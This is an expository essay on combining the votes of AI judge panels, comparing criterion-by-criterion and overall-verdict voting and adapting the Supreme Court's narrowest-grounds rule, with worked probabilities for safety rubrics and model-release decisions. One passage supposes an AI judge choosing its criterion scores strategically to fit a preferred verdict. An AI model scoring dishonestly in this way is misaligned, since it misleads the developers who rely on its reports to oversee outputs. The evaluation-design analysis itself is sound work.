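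The verdict vote is therefore stricter. It lets through fewer bad outputs but also rejects slightly more than half of the good ones. A majority vote makes a group more reliable than its members only if each member is right more than half the time. On good outputs, these judges reach the right verdict less than half the time, so adding judges would make the verdict vote worse on those outputs. Alabert and Farré (2018), in *The doctrinal paradox*, calculated the rates for eleven judges with the same 70% reliability. The reason vote accepts 85% of outputs that meet both criteria, while the verdict vote accepts only 47%. For outputs that meet just one, the reason vote wrongly accepts 7% and the verdict vote 1.5%.

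Longer rubrics widen the gap, even for much better judges. If a rubric has ten required criteria and each of three judges is right about each one 95% of the time, then by the same calculation they accept a perfect output 93% of the time by reason vote and 65% of the time by verdict vote. Each judge has ten chances to make a mistake, and a single mistake makes it reject the output. The reason vote discards any mistake that only one judge makes.

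When any one ground is enough for acceptance, the figures apply in reverse. If there are two possible grounds and neither applies, the reason vote correctly rejects the output 61% of the time and the verdict vote only 49%. A developer who chose the verdict vote for its strictness would therefore get the more lenient rule.

#### What to believe when the votes conflict

With three judges and two required criteria, the two methods of voting give different results in only one situation: one judge says the output meets both criteria, another says it meets only the first, and the third says it meets only the second. The two judges who each found a fault contradict each other on both criteria. If all three judges are equally reliable, those two cancel out, and the panel provides no more evidence than the judge who found no fault.

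The right decision then depends on how good the outputs usually are. If outputs meet each criterion half the time, the chance that this one meets both is $0.7^2 = 49\%$, and the panel might as well toss a coin. If 90% of outputs meet each criterion, the chance for each criterion is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.7}{0.9 \times 0.7 + 0.1 \times 0.3} = 95\%,$$

and the chance for both is 91%. The same reasoning works for the ibuprofen draft, which has one more vote for than against on every criterion. If 90% of drafts meet each criterion, the chance that this one meets all three is 87%, despite three votes to reject it. If only half do, the chance is 34%.

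This explains why the accuracy of the two votes depends on how often outputs meet the criteria. When outputs meet each of two criteria half the time, both votes are right about 81% of the time. When outputs meet each criterion 90% of the time, the reason vote is right 66% of the time and the verdict vote 56%. *Democratic answers to complex questions* (Bovens and Rabinowicz, 2006) also finds that the reason vote is usually, but not always, more accurate. The verdict vote does better when the panel is small, the judges are unreliable and few outputs deserve acceptance.

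#### When one mistake is worse than the other

Accepting a bad output may do far more harm than rejecting a good one. Alabert and Farré give each of these two mistakes a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and look for the vote with the lower weighted error rate. For bad outputs, they use the hardest case, in which the output meets one criterion and fails the other. With three judges, the vote on each reason is better exactly when the weight on wrong acceptances is below the judges' reliability.

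At 70% reliability, switching from the verdict vote to the reason vote adds 5.6 percentage points of wrong acceptances and removes 13.0 points of wrong rejections. The switch is worthwhile unless a wrong acceptance counts for more than about 2.3 times (13.0/5.6) as much as a wrong rejection. At 90% reliability, the threshold is 9 times. These weights must reflect how common each kind of output is as well as how much harm each mistake does. If only one output in a hundred is dangerous, wrong acceptances will be rare under either vote, so each must do correspondingly more harm to justify the verdict vote.

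#### How common conflicts are

With three judges at 70% reliability, the two votes conflict on 13% of outputs that meet both criteria, 6% of those that meet one and 2% of those that meet neither. Adding judges doesn't always reduce conflicts. When an output meets both criteria, conflicts become rarer as the panel grows if each judge is right on each criterion more than about 71% of the time, and almost certain if each is right less often. The threshold is the square root of one half, because a judge with that reliability has an even chance of reaching the right verdict on such an output.

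Liu and Xia proved a more general result that covers judges with different tendencies and any number of criteria. Depending on the judges and the rubric, the chance of a paradox is zero, shrinks as the panel grows, or stays substantial however large the panel is. They note that there is little data on how often the paradox occurs in practice, partly because courts decide few cases and keep their deliberations private. AI panels have neither limitation, so a developer who has already collected criterion answers and verdicts can run both votes on thousands of old outputs and count the conflicts.

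A low count of conflicts may mean that the judges are reliable or that they don't really assess the criteria separately. The two votes never conflict if each judge is either right about both criteria or wrong about both. The judges that Feuer and colleagues tested gave nearly the same scores on every criterion, and such judges would rarely produce the paradox.

### Being right for the right reasons

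A panel can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. Suppose an answer is accurate but reveals somebody's home address, and the judges reject it because they wrongly think it has a factual error. The panel was right to reject the answer, but if the chatbot receives the panel's reason as feedback, it will correct the wrong thing.

*Democracy and Argument*, a shorter version of Bovens and Rabinowicz's article, gives formulas for how often each vote avoids such mistakes. The reason vote is right for the right reasons when a majority is right about the first criterion and a majority is right about the second. For three judges at 70% reliability, that happens $0.784^2 = 61\%$ of the time, whether the output meets both criteria, one or neither. The verdict vote is right for the right reasons when most judges are right about both criteria, which happens 49% of the time in each of these cases.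 When an output meets neither criterion, the verdict vote is right 98% of the time, but in half of those cases fewer than two judges have assessed both criteria correctly.

The reason vote can never do worse than the verdict vote by this standard. If two of the three judges are right about both criteria, a majority is right about each one. But a majority can be right about each criterion even when only one judge is right about both, as when judges 2 and 3 are right about the dose and judges 1 and 3 are right about the warnings.

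Hartmann and Sprenger (2011), in *Judgment aggregation and the problem of tracking the truth*, object that this comparison is unfair to the verdict vote. It counts the panel as wrong whenever no majority shares the same full set of answers, but the panel could adopt the most common set. They suggest comparing the reason vote with that method, with the first judge on the list breaking ties. For three judges at 70% reliability, that method gets both criteria right 57% of the time, so most of the gap between 49% and 61% came from how Bovens and Rabinowicz counted ties.

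The reason vote still does best. Hartmann and Sprenger prove that if judges are equally reliable, are right more than half the time, and make independent errors, no other unbiased method is more likely to get every criterion right. "Unbiased" means that the method does not favour a yes over a no on any criterion. The result holds for any number of judges and any proportion of good outputs. But they also found that adopting the most common set is often only slightly less reliable, and it ensures that at least one judge holds the panel's position. This could be useful if the developer has to show somebody a coherent written explanation.

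According to Hartmann and Sprenger, the right reasons matter most when people can contest a decision or when a bad explanation would damage the decision-maker's reputation. A job applicant who was rightly turned down, but for the wrong reason, has grounds for an appeal, and so does a user whom a developer suspends for the wrong violation.

### Which vote to use

*A general method for deciding about logically constrained issues* (2010) reports that Kornhauser and Sager once admitted they had "no clear understanding" of how a court should proceed when the paradox arises. In *The One and the Many*, they suggest a "metavote", in which the judges vote on which method to use. The judges would first discuss matters such as whether the outcome or the reasons are more important, whether the issues are independent, and how serious the consequences are.

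An AI developer can settle these questions for the whole panel, and should do so before seeing any votes, because anyone who chooses the method after seeing the votes also chooses the result.

| Situation | Better vote | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot gets feedback on each criterion, or the program records a violation | Reason vote | It is more often right about each criterion |
| The rubric has many required criteria and most outputs are good | Reason vote | One judge's isolated mistake doesn't sink a good output |
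| All criteria are required and a wrong acceptance is much worse than a wrong rejection | Verdict vote | It accepts only if a majority of judges find no fault at all |
| Any one ground is enough and a wrong acceptance is much worse | Reason vote | It accepts only if a majority supports the same ground |
| The rubric may leave out important faults | Verdict vote | Judges can reject an output for a fault that has no criterion |
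| Judges tend to ignore the rubric or add preferences of their own | Reason vote | Only their answers to the listed criteria count |
| The panel chooses several edits that affect each other | Neither | The judges should compare complete versions |

Approving a new model for release could fall under either of the two rows about wrong acceptances. If the model must pass every safety criterion, the verdict vote is more cautious. If the developer accepts any one of several arguments that the model is safe, the reason vote is more cautious and also ensures that a majority supports at least one argument.

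One weakness of the reason vote, which the accuracy figures don't show, is that the result can depend on how the rubric divides up the questions. Suppose an answer needs either a written warning or the number of a poison helpline. Judge 1 finds an adequate warning but no usable number, judge 2 finds the opposite, and judge 3 finds neither. If the rubric lists the warning and the number as separate criteria, both fail by two votes to one and the panel rejects the answer. If it has a single criterion, that the answer contains at least one of them, the answer passes by two to one. Bovens and Rabinowicz call this instability, and list it among the problems their model leaves open. The verdict vote doesn't have this problem, because each judge combines its own findings before anyone counts the votes. A developer who uses a reason vote should therefore fix the criteria before testing the panel,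 and rerun some of the conflicts with the criteria merged or split to see whether the result changes.

Some questions also can't be answered separately. In Kornhauser and Sager's example, a judge who thinks there was no valid contract can only say whether the defendant breached it by imagining that there was one. An AI judge that finds no warning in an answer has the same difficulty if the rubric's next question is whether the warning is accurate. The program could count that judge's second answer as a no, leave it out or ask the judge to guess, and each choice could change the majority. It is better to ask one question, such as "Does the answer have an accurate warning?"

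Finally, a reason vote lets judges vote strategically. A judge that would reject a draft because of its dose, but predicts that the others will pass the dose, can also mark down the warnings to make rejection more likely. In a verdict vote, this would make no difference. AI judges that never see each other's answers have less information for predicting votes than committee members do, but a judge that chose its criterion scores to fit its verdict would have the same effect. The developer can make this harder by not telling the judges how the program will combine their answers, and by collecting some criterion answers in calls that don't ask for a verdict.

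## Applying the narrowest-grounds rule

The narrowest-grounds rule selects one of the winning side's grounds by comparing only what each would accept, so the judges don't need to vote again. A program could make the same comparison.

### Why the rule worked for *Memoirs*

The case began when the attorney general of Massachusetts asked a court to declare *Fanny Hill*, a novel from about 1750, obscene. Several professors of English testified that it had literary merit. The state's highest court accepted that the book might have some minimal literary value, but held that a book could be obscene without being "unqualifiedly worthless". At the U.S. Supreme Court, Justice Brennan wrote an opinion for three justices that rejected this holding. Under his test, a state could ban a book only if its dominant theme appealed to a prurient interest in sex, it was patently offensive by community standards,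 and it was utterly without redeeming social value. Each condition applied separately, so even slight social value protected a very offensive book.

The U.S. Supreme Court gave its reasoning in *Marks v. United States* (1977) in only a few sentences. Three justices, including Brennan, had supported Brennan's opinion, and Justices Black and Douglas had agreed with the result "on broader grounds", so Brennan's test was the holding. The Court didn't spell out the arithmetic. Black and Douglas would have protected every book, so any book that Brennan's test protected had five votes out of nine.

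Justice Stewart, who would have let the government suppress only hard-core pornography, is harder to place. Neither his ground nor Brennan's is narrower than the other, because only Brennan's test would protect a hard-core work with a trace of social value, and only Stewart's would protect a worthless and offensive book that fell short of hard-core. Stearns (2018), in *Brief of Law Professors as Amici Curiae in Support of Neither Party*, calls this a trivial problem, because Brennan's opinion controls wherever one puts Stewart, even among the dissenters. That is right for *Memoirs*, where the other five votes were enough, but it means the Court's own model case fits the rule only if one ignores a member of the winning side.

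### Turning the rule into a procedure

"Narrowest" can be defined exactly for an AI panel. The procedure below is a proposal adapted from the legal rule, so a developer should test it on old outputs before relying on it.

1. Write each accepting judge's ground as a rule, and collect a varied set of test outputs.
2. Apply every ground to every test output, and list the outputs that each ground accepts.
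3. For each pair of grounds, check whether one accepts everything that the other accepts.
4. If every pair passes, the grounds are nested, and the one with the smallest set is the narrowest. If any pair fails, look at the *overlap*, meaning the outputs that all the grounds accept. A ground whose set is exactly the overlap is still the narrowest. If there is no such ground, the rule gives no answer.

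The reason for taking the smallest set is that everyone on the winning side accepts whatever it accepts. Let $W$ be the judges who accepted the original output, $A_j$ the set of outputs that judge $j$'s ground accepts, and $A_m$ the smallest of these sets. Because the sets are nested, $A_m$ lies inside every other one. Take any output $x$ in $A_m$. Then

$$x \in A_m \subseteq A_j \quad \text{for every judge } j \text{ in } W,$$

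so $x$ is in every accepting judge's set. If the judges in $W$ are a majority of the panel, a majority accepts $x$.

The proof applies to the judges' stated grounds, so if a judge's votes don't match its stated ground, the guarantee covers only what the ground would accept. The developer can avoid this problem by having the judges vote on the test outputs and using those votes to define the sets, but this requires more model calls.

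A single output that the supposedly narrower ground accepts and the broader one rejects shows that the two grounds are not nested, but no number of test outputs can prove that they are. If such outputs make up 1% of all outputs, a random sample of 300 will contain none of them about 5% of the time ($0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$). The developer should therefore also write some unusual cases that the narrower ground might accept and the broader one might reject.

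When the panel rejects an output, the sets should contain the outputs that each ground would reject. The narrowest ground is therefore cautious when the panel accepts, because it lets the fewest outputs through, but permissive when the panel rejects, because it blocks the fewest.

#### Five judges with nested grounds

Five judges assess the bleach answer, which passes three votes to two. Judge 1 would accept anything public, Judge 2 anything that the product's maker or a health agency has published, and Judge 3 anything printed on a product's label. Judges 4 and 5 reject the answer and would reject every other output in the table. The last column becomes relevant later.

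| Output | Judge 1: public | Judge 2: maker or health agency | Judge 3: on a label | Judge 3 with a different ground: works as a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bleach answer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A health agency's warning about pool chlorine, not on any label | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| How bleach is made, from the maker's website | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The toxicology answer | Yes | No | No | No |
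| A warning against mixing two products, from unpublished tests | No | No | No | Yes |

Judge 1's ground accepts four of these outputs, judge 2's accepts three of those four, and judge 3's accepts one of those three. Because the sets are nested, judge 3's ground, "accept anything printed on a product's label", is the holding. Someone who applies it to new outputs will never accept anything that judges 1 and 2 would have rejected.

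#### One changed ground

If judge 3 instead accepts the bleach answer because it works as a warning, the verdict is still three to two, but no ground is narrowest. The sets of answers that judges 2 and 3 would accept overlap, but neither contains the other. Of the two, only judge 2 would accept the account of how bleach is made, and only judge 3 would accept the warning from unpublished tests.

The three grounds still overlap. All of them allow the bleach answer and the pool warning, so the overlap amounts to "accept any warning that the maker or a health agency has published". A developer can safely accept outputs under this rule, since three of the five judges would accept each of them. But none of the judges stated the rule. Judge 2's ground doesn't require the answer to be a warning, and judge 3's applies no matter who published it. Writing the rule into the rubric as the panel's view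 would therefore attribute to the panel a position it never took.

### When the narrowest ground is too strict

The proof covers claims that succeed on the narrowest ground. Courts also use the rule to refuse claims that the narrowest ground doesn't cover, and that use needs a separate argument.

Let the panel have $n$ judges, of whom $w$ accepted the output and $s$ hold the narrowest ground. An output outside the narrowest set has those $s$ judges against it, and probably also the $n - w$ judges who rejected the original. That makes a majority if

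$$s + (n - w) > \frac{n}{2}.$$

In the nested example, $1 + 2 = 3$ of the five judges would reject anything that isn't on a label, so the label rule predicts both when the panel will accept and when it will reject. In *Memoirs*, the corresponding group was six of the nine justices, three who held the narrowest ground and three who dissented.

This fails when all the judges agree on the verdict. Suppose judges 4 and 5 had also accepted the bleach answer, on the ground that the information is public. The narrowest ground is still judge 3's, so the rule would reject the health agency's warning about pool chlorine, although four of the five judges would accept it. In general, $n - w$ is zero when a panel is unanimous, so the condition holds only if more than half of the judges already share the narrowest ground, in which case the rule isn't needed. So whenever a unanimous panel has nested grounds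 and none with a majority, the rule adopts the standard of the most demanding judge, which is stricter than what most of the panel would accept.

Courts have the same problem in a milder form. The *median* justice is the one in the middle when all nine are ordered from broadest to narrowest, and no majority exists without that justice's vote. With five justices on the winning side, the narrowest of them is the median. With six or more, the narrowest may be further out than the median. Rivero and colleagues (2022), whose work Sanchez (2025) reviews in a thesis on the rule, looked for cases in which the narrowest opinion and the median one differ, and found 23. Sanchez also cites a count of 213 plurality decisions between 1955 and 2010, 3.3% of the Court's cases. The two counts may not cover the same years, but they suggest that the rule selects an opinion other than the median one in about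 a tenth of plurality decisions. The share could be much higher for AI panels because they are often unanimous.

### How the rule broke down in court

#### A middle position that wasn't inside the broad one

Federal sentencing guidelines recommend a range of prison terms for each offence. If the Sentencing Commission later lowers a range, prisoners whose sentences were "based on" it can ask for a shorter term. In *Freeman v. United States* (2011), the Supreme Court considered whether this applies to prisoners who pleaded guilty in return for an agreed sentence. Four justices, led by Justice Kennedy, thought it generally does, because a judge consults the guidelines before accepting any agreement. Four dissenters, led by Chief Justice Roberts, thought an agreed sentence is based on the agreement and never on the guidelines. Justice Sotomayor alone thought it depends on whether the agreement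 itself relies on a guideline range. Freeman's agreement did, so he won five votes to four.

Erik Hughes had a similar agreement, but it didn't mention a range in the way Sotomayor required. The Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit treated her opinion as the holding and turned him down. It quoted a remark by Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals judge, that "'sometimes' is a middle ground between 'always' and 'never'". But other appeals judges had already pointed out that her opinion is the more generous one when the agreement names a guideline range and the sentencing judge thinks that range is wrong but accepts the agreed sentence for unrelated reasons.

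| | Freeman | Hughes | The imagined case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy and three others | Eligible | Eligible | Not eligible |
| Sotomayor | Eligible | Not eligible | Eligible |
| Roberts and three others | Not eligible | Not eligible | Not eligible |

The last two columns show that Kennedy's and Sotomayor's grounds cross. Stearns answers that the imagined case comes from a quirk in the wording of Sotomayor's opinion, that neither Freeman nor Hughes raised it, and that her ground is narrower because it gives relief in fewer future cases. That last point compares how many cases fall in each set, but the proof needs one set to lie inside the other. In the imagined case, a court that followed Sotomayor would grant relief that eight of the nine justices would have refused. Such cases may be rare enough for a court to tolerate. An AI developer who accepts the smaller set in place of a nested one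 should at least know which outputs break the guarantee, and can use step 3 to list them.

Hughes took his case to the Supreme Court, which agreed to hear three questions, two of them about how *Marks* works. SCOTUSblog reported that the justices reached a majority on the sentencing question and thought it "unnecessary to consider" the *Marks* rule.

#### A holding that eight justices rejected

In *Apodaca v. Oregon* (1972), the Supreme Court considered whether a state can convict someone of a serious crime without a unanimous jury. Five justices said yes, but their reasons contradicted each other.

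| | Does the Sixth Amendment require a unanimous jury? | Does it bind the states exactly as it binds the federal government? | Can states convict without unanimity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality (four) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Powell (one) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Dissent (four) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 5–4 | Yes, 8–1 | Yes, 5–4 |

This is another instance of the doctrinal paradox, because the majority answers to the first two questions imply that states need unanimous juries, and the Court held the opposite. The set procedure still handles the case easily. Justice Powell would uphold non-unanimous convictions in state courts, and the plurality would uphold them in both state and federal courts. The convictions Powell would uphold are a subset of those the plurality would uphold, so his ground is the narrowest, even though the other eight justices rejected the theory behind it. It correctly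 predicts that all five would uphold a non-unanimous state conviction.

The Congressional Research Service notes that courts disagree about whether to measure narrowness by the reasoning of the opinions or by their results. *Apodaca* has a narrowest opinion if narrowness is measured by results, but not if it is measured by reasoning, because Powell denied what the plurality asserted. The set procedure measures only results, so it certifies only a list of outputs. A developer who copies the winning judge's explanation into the rubric along with the list may be copying a theory that the other judges' explanations contradict.

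The Court returned to the question in *Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020), after a jury voted ten to two to convict Evangelisto Ramos of murder and he received a life sentence. It held that states do need unanimous juries, but the justices disagreed about whether *Apodaca* was a precedent. Justice Gorsuch and two others thought it had never set one, because one justice writing alone can't bind the Court to a theory it has already rejected. Three dissenters thought the result was binding even if Powell's reasoning was not. Justices Sotomayor and Kavanaugh treated *Apodaca* as a precedent and voted to overrule it. Kavanaugh counted six justices who thought *Apodaca* was a precedent and a different six who thought the Court should overrule it.

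#### Appeals courts that read the same decision differently

A few weeks later, five justices struck down a Louisiana abortion law in *June Medical Services v. Russo* (2020). Four of them weighed the law's benefits against its burdens, as a majority had done in *Whole Woman's Health v. Hellerstedt* (2016). Chief Justice Roberts supplied the fifth vote because the law was so similar to the one struck down in 2016, but he and the four dissenters rejected the weighing test. A lower court could therefore conclude that the test no longer applied, because five justices had rejected it, or that it still applied, because only one of those five was on the winning side and no majority opinion had replaced the 2016 decision. Davis (2024) cites the appeals courts' conflicting interpretations as evidence that the Supreme Court needs to explain the narrowest-grounds rule. The question about abortion laws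 became moot in 2022, when the Court ended the constitutional right to abortion, but the disagreement over how to interpret split decisions remains.

Stearns argues in *Modeling Narrowest Grounds* (2021) that Roberts's opinion plainly controlled and that the other justices acted as though they knew it. On his account, the four who voted with Roberts could have made his opinion a majority by joining it. They declined because the Supreme Court treats only majority opinions as binding on itself, and a majority for Roberts's ground could have displaced the broader 2016 precedent. If he is right, the justices withheld a majority on purpose, which the judges on an AI panel never do.

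Courts disagreed even more over a 2008 decision than over *June Medical*. One appeals court found four different readings of it in other courts' opinions, rejected them all and adopted a fifth.

### Rival readings of the rule

Williams, in *Plurality Decisions and the Ambiguity of Precedential Authority* (2022), compares six approaches that judges and scholars have taken to split decisions.

- *Logical subset*: one opinion controls if it fits entirely inside the broader ones. Otherwise the decision binds nobody, or binds only on its exact facts.
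- *Fifth vote*: the opinion of the median justice controls, because it best predicts the next case or because a majority would settle for it if forced to choose.
- *Issue by issue*: any legal point that a majority supports is binding, even if some of that majority dissented.
- *All opinions*: a later court applies every opinion to the new facts, dissents included, and adopts the result that most justices would reach.
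- *Shared agreement*: a later court can follow whichever winning opinion it finds most persuasive, provided that it reaches the same result as the winning side in every case on which their opinions would all agree. Williams proposed this one, in *Questioning Marks* (2017).
- *No precedent*: the decision settles only its own case.

The five-judge example with crossing grounds shows clearly how they differ. Judge 1 accepts anything public, judge 2 accepts anything from the maker or a health agency, and judge 3 accepts anything that works as a warning. Judges 4 and 5 reject everything listed. "Open" means whoever applies the verdict can decide either way.

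| Reading | Do rejecting judges count? | Pool warning | How bleach is made | Toxicology answer | Warning from unpublished tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical subset | No | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Fifth vote (here the third) | Only to find the middle | Accept | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Issue by issue | Yes | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| All opinions | Yes | Accept | Reject | Reject | Reject |
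| Shared agreement | No | Accept | Open | Open | Open |
| No precedent | No | Open | Open | Open | Open |

The fifth-vote reading is mostly unclear because the judges have no single order, so any of the three could be in the middle. All three would accept the pool warning, so that cell has an answer. The issue-by-issue reading gives the strangest result. Judge 1 would presumably agree with judge 2 that official publication is enough, but nobody else would, so no ground has more than two votes out of five. For each ground, a majority therefore thinks it is not enough, which would require rejecting the bleach answer itself. Williams notes that this reading occasionally produces rules that cannot be reconciled with the result of the case they come from, as in *Tidewater*.

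#### Whether dissents count

Most of the disagreement between these readings is about whether dissents should count in working out the rule. The argument against counting them is that a holding should explain the judgment, which the dissenters voted against, while the argument for counting them is that the dissenters will vote in later cases. After *Rapanos v. United States* (2006), a four-one-four decision about which waters the federal government can regulate, the dissenters pointed out that they would find federal power wherever either of the other two tests was satisfied. At least one appeals court followed that instruction. It was a good prediction of how the Court would vote, because the four dissenters plus the author of either test made at least five. But neither the plurality nor the concurring justice had proposed the resulting rule that satisfying either test is enough.

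Williams traces the readings to three ideas of what precedent is for: explaining a judgment, predicting what the court will do, or recording the rules that a majority has declared. The shared-agreement reading fits the first idea, the all-opinions reading fits the second, and the issue-by-issue and no-precedent readings fit the third. Williams finds that the logical-subset and fifth-vote readings fit none of the three well, although lower courts use them widely. Both seem to depend either on a logical mistake about what the justices agreed on or on doubtful guesses about views they never stated.

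Williams argues that prediction is a weak basis for precedent in court because plurality decisions are close, the Supreme Court rarely takes another case on the point, and justices retire. These objections mostly don't apply to an AI panel whose model versions stay fixed. A developer forecasting the panel's vote on the next output will do better by including the rejecting judges, since they will vote too. But their reasons don't help when the developer is explaining to a user why the panel accepted an output. One panel can sensibly use both readings, as long as nobody presents the forecast as the panel's reason.

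### Re's case for abandoning the rule

In *Brief of Professor Richard M. Re as Amicus Curiae* (2018), Re urged the Supreme Court to drop *Marks* when it heard Hughes's case. Under his alternative, a decision sets a precedent only if a majority expressly agrees on a rule. Otherwise, lower courts remain free to work out the answer themselves, treating the separate opinions as advice.

Re mainly objects to the idea that a judge who supports a broad rule must also support a narrower one. He calls this the fallacy of division, the assumption that what is true of a whole is true of its parts. Salt is edible, but it contains chlorine, which is toxic. In Re's legal example, four justices think the government can never prosecute political protest, and a fifth thinks it can prosecute only communists. The four would protect everyone the fifth would, and communists too, but it would be absurd to say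 that they therefore support a rule with an exception for communists. They may think that singling out one political group is worse than almost anything else the government could do. Likewise, Black and Douglas may have rejected Brennan's test in *Memoirs* because they didn't want judges to assess a book's social value.

This doesn't refute the proof about nested sets, which concerns results. The four justices would protect everyone whom the fifth would protect, but they don't share the fifth's exception, the part of the rule that denies some people protection. So the nested procedure supports "accept what the narrowest ground accepts", but Re's objection decisively refutes the further claim that the whole winning side endorses "and nothing else".

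Re also argues that the rule gives power to outliers. In *Freeman*, the plurality called Sotomayor's approach "erroneous" and the dissent called it "arbitrary and unworkable", yet many courts applied it in sentencing for years. *Rules Standards and Fractured Courts* (Morse, 2010) describes a related bias toward flexible standards over firm rules. A justice who wants to weigh the circumstances of each case tends to end up between one group that says "always" and another that says "never", and so can impose a flexible standard even when most of the Court would prefer a firm rule. Among five AI judges, two might accept all answers about mixing cleaning products, two might accept none, and the fifth might say that it depends. The narrowest ground would then be "it depends", which would add little to a rubric.

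*Beyond the Marks Rule* (Re, 2019) also makes a procedural complaint. *Marks* took the rule from a footnote in an earlier plurality opinion and, Re says, gave no justification for it. Re also objects to the burden on later courts, which must guess whether the justices agreed when the justices could have said so themselves.

### Stearns's defence

Stearns thinks that the rule works in most cases and that critics have generalised from a few hard ones. It works when the opinions can be ranked along one dimension, such as how much they protect books. The middle opinion is then the Condorcet winner (it would beat each of the others in a head-to-head vote), because justices at either end prefer it to the opinion at the other end. In *Memoirs*, that was Brennan's opinion.

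The rule fails when the opinions differ along two dimensions. Stearns's test for this is whether two opinions on the winning side answer the deciding questions in opposite ways, while the dissent agrees with each of them on one question but reaches the other result. The standard example is *Kassel*, the case about Iowa's ban on certain trucks. Justice Powell's group of four weighed the ban's safety benefits against its burden on trade, and allowed Iowa to defend it with arguments that its legislators had never considered. Justice Brennan's group of two deferred to the state on that balance, but looked only at the legislators' actual reasons, which they thought were protectionist. The three dissenters deferred to the state and also allowed the new arguments, so they would have upheld the law. Neither winning opinion is narrower than the other, and the majority views on the two questions, with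 five justices for deference and seven for allowing the new arguments, together lead to the dissent's result.

This test is useful for an AI panel because it needs only the judges' answers on each criterion, not a set of test outputs. If the majority answers on the criteria lead to the losing verdict, the developer shouldn't look for a narrowest ground based on reasons. In *Apodaca*, which fits this pattern, the narrowest set of results came with reasoning that hardly anyone accepted.

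Stearns concedes that justices rarely reveal how they would rank each other's opinions. A justice who wants "always" might prefer "never" to a vague middle position, in which case the middle isn't the Condorcet winner. Stearns argues that lower courts should presume that no justice has such a preference unless one shows it, for instance by switching votes. The developer of AI judges doesn't need this presumption, because the developer can ask each judge to rank the grounds.

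The rest of the defence concerns incentives, on which Stearns and Re disagree. Re thinks that *Marks* tempts justices to write separately so that their own opinion will be the narrowest ground, while Stearns thinks that it encourages them to join majorities. In *Adarand Constructors v. Pena* (1995), Justice O'Connor wrote that courts must examine racial preferences in government contracts strictly, but that some might survive. Justice Scalia thought almost none should, but joined most of her opinion. Stearns argues that her narrower view would have controlled the lower courts whether or not he joined, and that by joining he gave her opinion the majority needed to overrule an earlier case. Both accounts of the incentives are plausible, and neither brief measures which effect is larger. This half of the debate has no bearing on AI judges that answer separately, because they have no colleagues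 to join or outmanoeuvre.

Stearns's concern about guidance does carry over. Lower courts have to decide cases while they wait for the Supreme Court to rule again, and an imperfect rule may serve them better than none. Courts outside the federal system seem to agree. Stearns found that 13 of the 16 states that have settled the question apply the narrowest-grounds rule to their own highest courts, and an English judge used much the same rule in 1942.

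The developer of an AI panel can usually ask the judges directly, without waiting for a later case. In the crossing example, judge 1 accepts anything public, while judge 2 relies on a narrower ground about makers and health agencies. The developer can ask all five judges whether they accept the narrower ground, rather than infer whether judge 1 does. If three answer yes, the ground has the express majority that Re requires. If judge 1 answers no, perhaps because its reasoning gives official sources no special treatment, the developer has avoided the mistake Re describes.

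## Estimating how much evidence the agreement gives

Lower courts apply the narrowest-grounds rule without asking whether the Supreme Court reached the right result, because the decision binds them either way. The developer of an AI panel does have to ask whether the verdict is right. How strongly the judges' agreement supports the verdict depends on what they think of each other's reasons and on whether they tend to make the same mistakes. Agreement for three different reasons might be stronger evidence than agreement for one, because three lines of support lead to the same verdict, or it might be weaker, because each reason has only one supporter.

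### Three judges with three grounds

Suppose a developer is allowed to release a new model if at least one of three grounds holds: the model doesn't know enough to help anyone build a weapon, it reliably refuses to help, or a filter blocks such help before it reaches the user. Three AI judges read the test results and all vote for release, but each relies on a different ground. Estimating the chance that they are right requires four assumptions.

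- Before anyone judges, each ground has a 50% chance of holding, and the three are independent of each other.
- Release is safe exactly when at least one ground holds.
- A judge who examines a ground is right about it 80% of the time, whether or not it holds.
- Errors are independent, both between judges and between grounds.

All three grounds fail $0.5^3 = 12.5\%$ of the time, so the chance that release is safe starts at 87.5%.

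A yes from one of these judges is four times as likely when the ground holds (80%) as when it doesn't (20%), so it multiplies the odds on that ground by four. A no divides them by four. If each judge examined only its own ground, every ground has one yes. Its odds go from even to four to one, which is 80%, and the chance that at least one ground holds is

$$1 - 0.2^3 = 99.2\%.$$

Now suppose each judge examined all three grounds, said yes to its own and rejected the other two. Every ground has one yes and two noes. The yes cancels one no, and the remaining no lowers the odds to one to four, which is 20%. The chance that at least one ground holds is

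$$1 - 0.8^3 = 48.8\%.$$

The vote for release is three to none either way, but in this case the model the panel approved looks much less safe than it did before anyone judged it. It would look less safe whatever the starting odds, not just at 50%, because one yes and two noes lower the odds on each ground. With only two judges and two grounds, each yes would cancel a no, so the panel's unanimous approval wouldn't be evidence for or against safety.

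The same arithmetic works for other patterns of votes.

| What the judges examined and how they voted | Chance that each ground holds | Chance that at least one holds |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has judged yet | 50%, 50%, 50% | 87.5% |
| Each examined only its own ground and said yes | 80%, 80%, 80% | 99.2% |
| Each examined all three and said yes only to its own | 20%, 20%, 20% | 48.8% |
| All examined only the refusals and said yes | 50%, 98.5%, 50% | 99.6% |
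| All examined all three and said yes only to the refusals | 1.5%, 98.5%, 1.5% | 98.5% |
| The grounds got one, two and three yeses, as in the bleach example | 20%, 80%, 98.5% | 99.8% |

Most panels record one reason per judge, which fits both the 99% case and the 49% case. Suppose each judge examined each of the other grounds with probability $e$ and would have mentioned any that it thought held. It then stays silent about a ground with probability $1 - 0.8e$ if the ground holds and $1 - 0.2e$ if it doesn't. One yes and two silences leave the odds unchanged when

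$$4\left(\frac{1 - 0.8e}{1 - 0.2e}\right)^2 = 1,$$

which gives $e = 5/7$, or about 71%. If the judges examined the other grounds more often than that, their agreement makes release look less safe than before. In practice a judge's silence is hard to interpret, so it is much easier to ask each judge about every ground.

### Three judges with the same ground

If the judges' errors are independent, the verdict is about equally likely to be right whether three judges confirm the same ground (99.6%) or each confirms a different one (99.2%). The difference matters more to anyone who relies on a particular ground, such as that the model reliably refuses. That ground is 98.5% likely to be true if all three judges confirm it, but only 80% likely if just one does.

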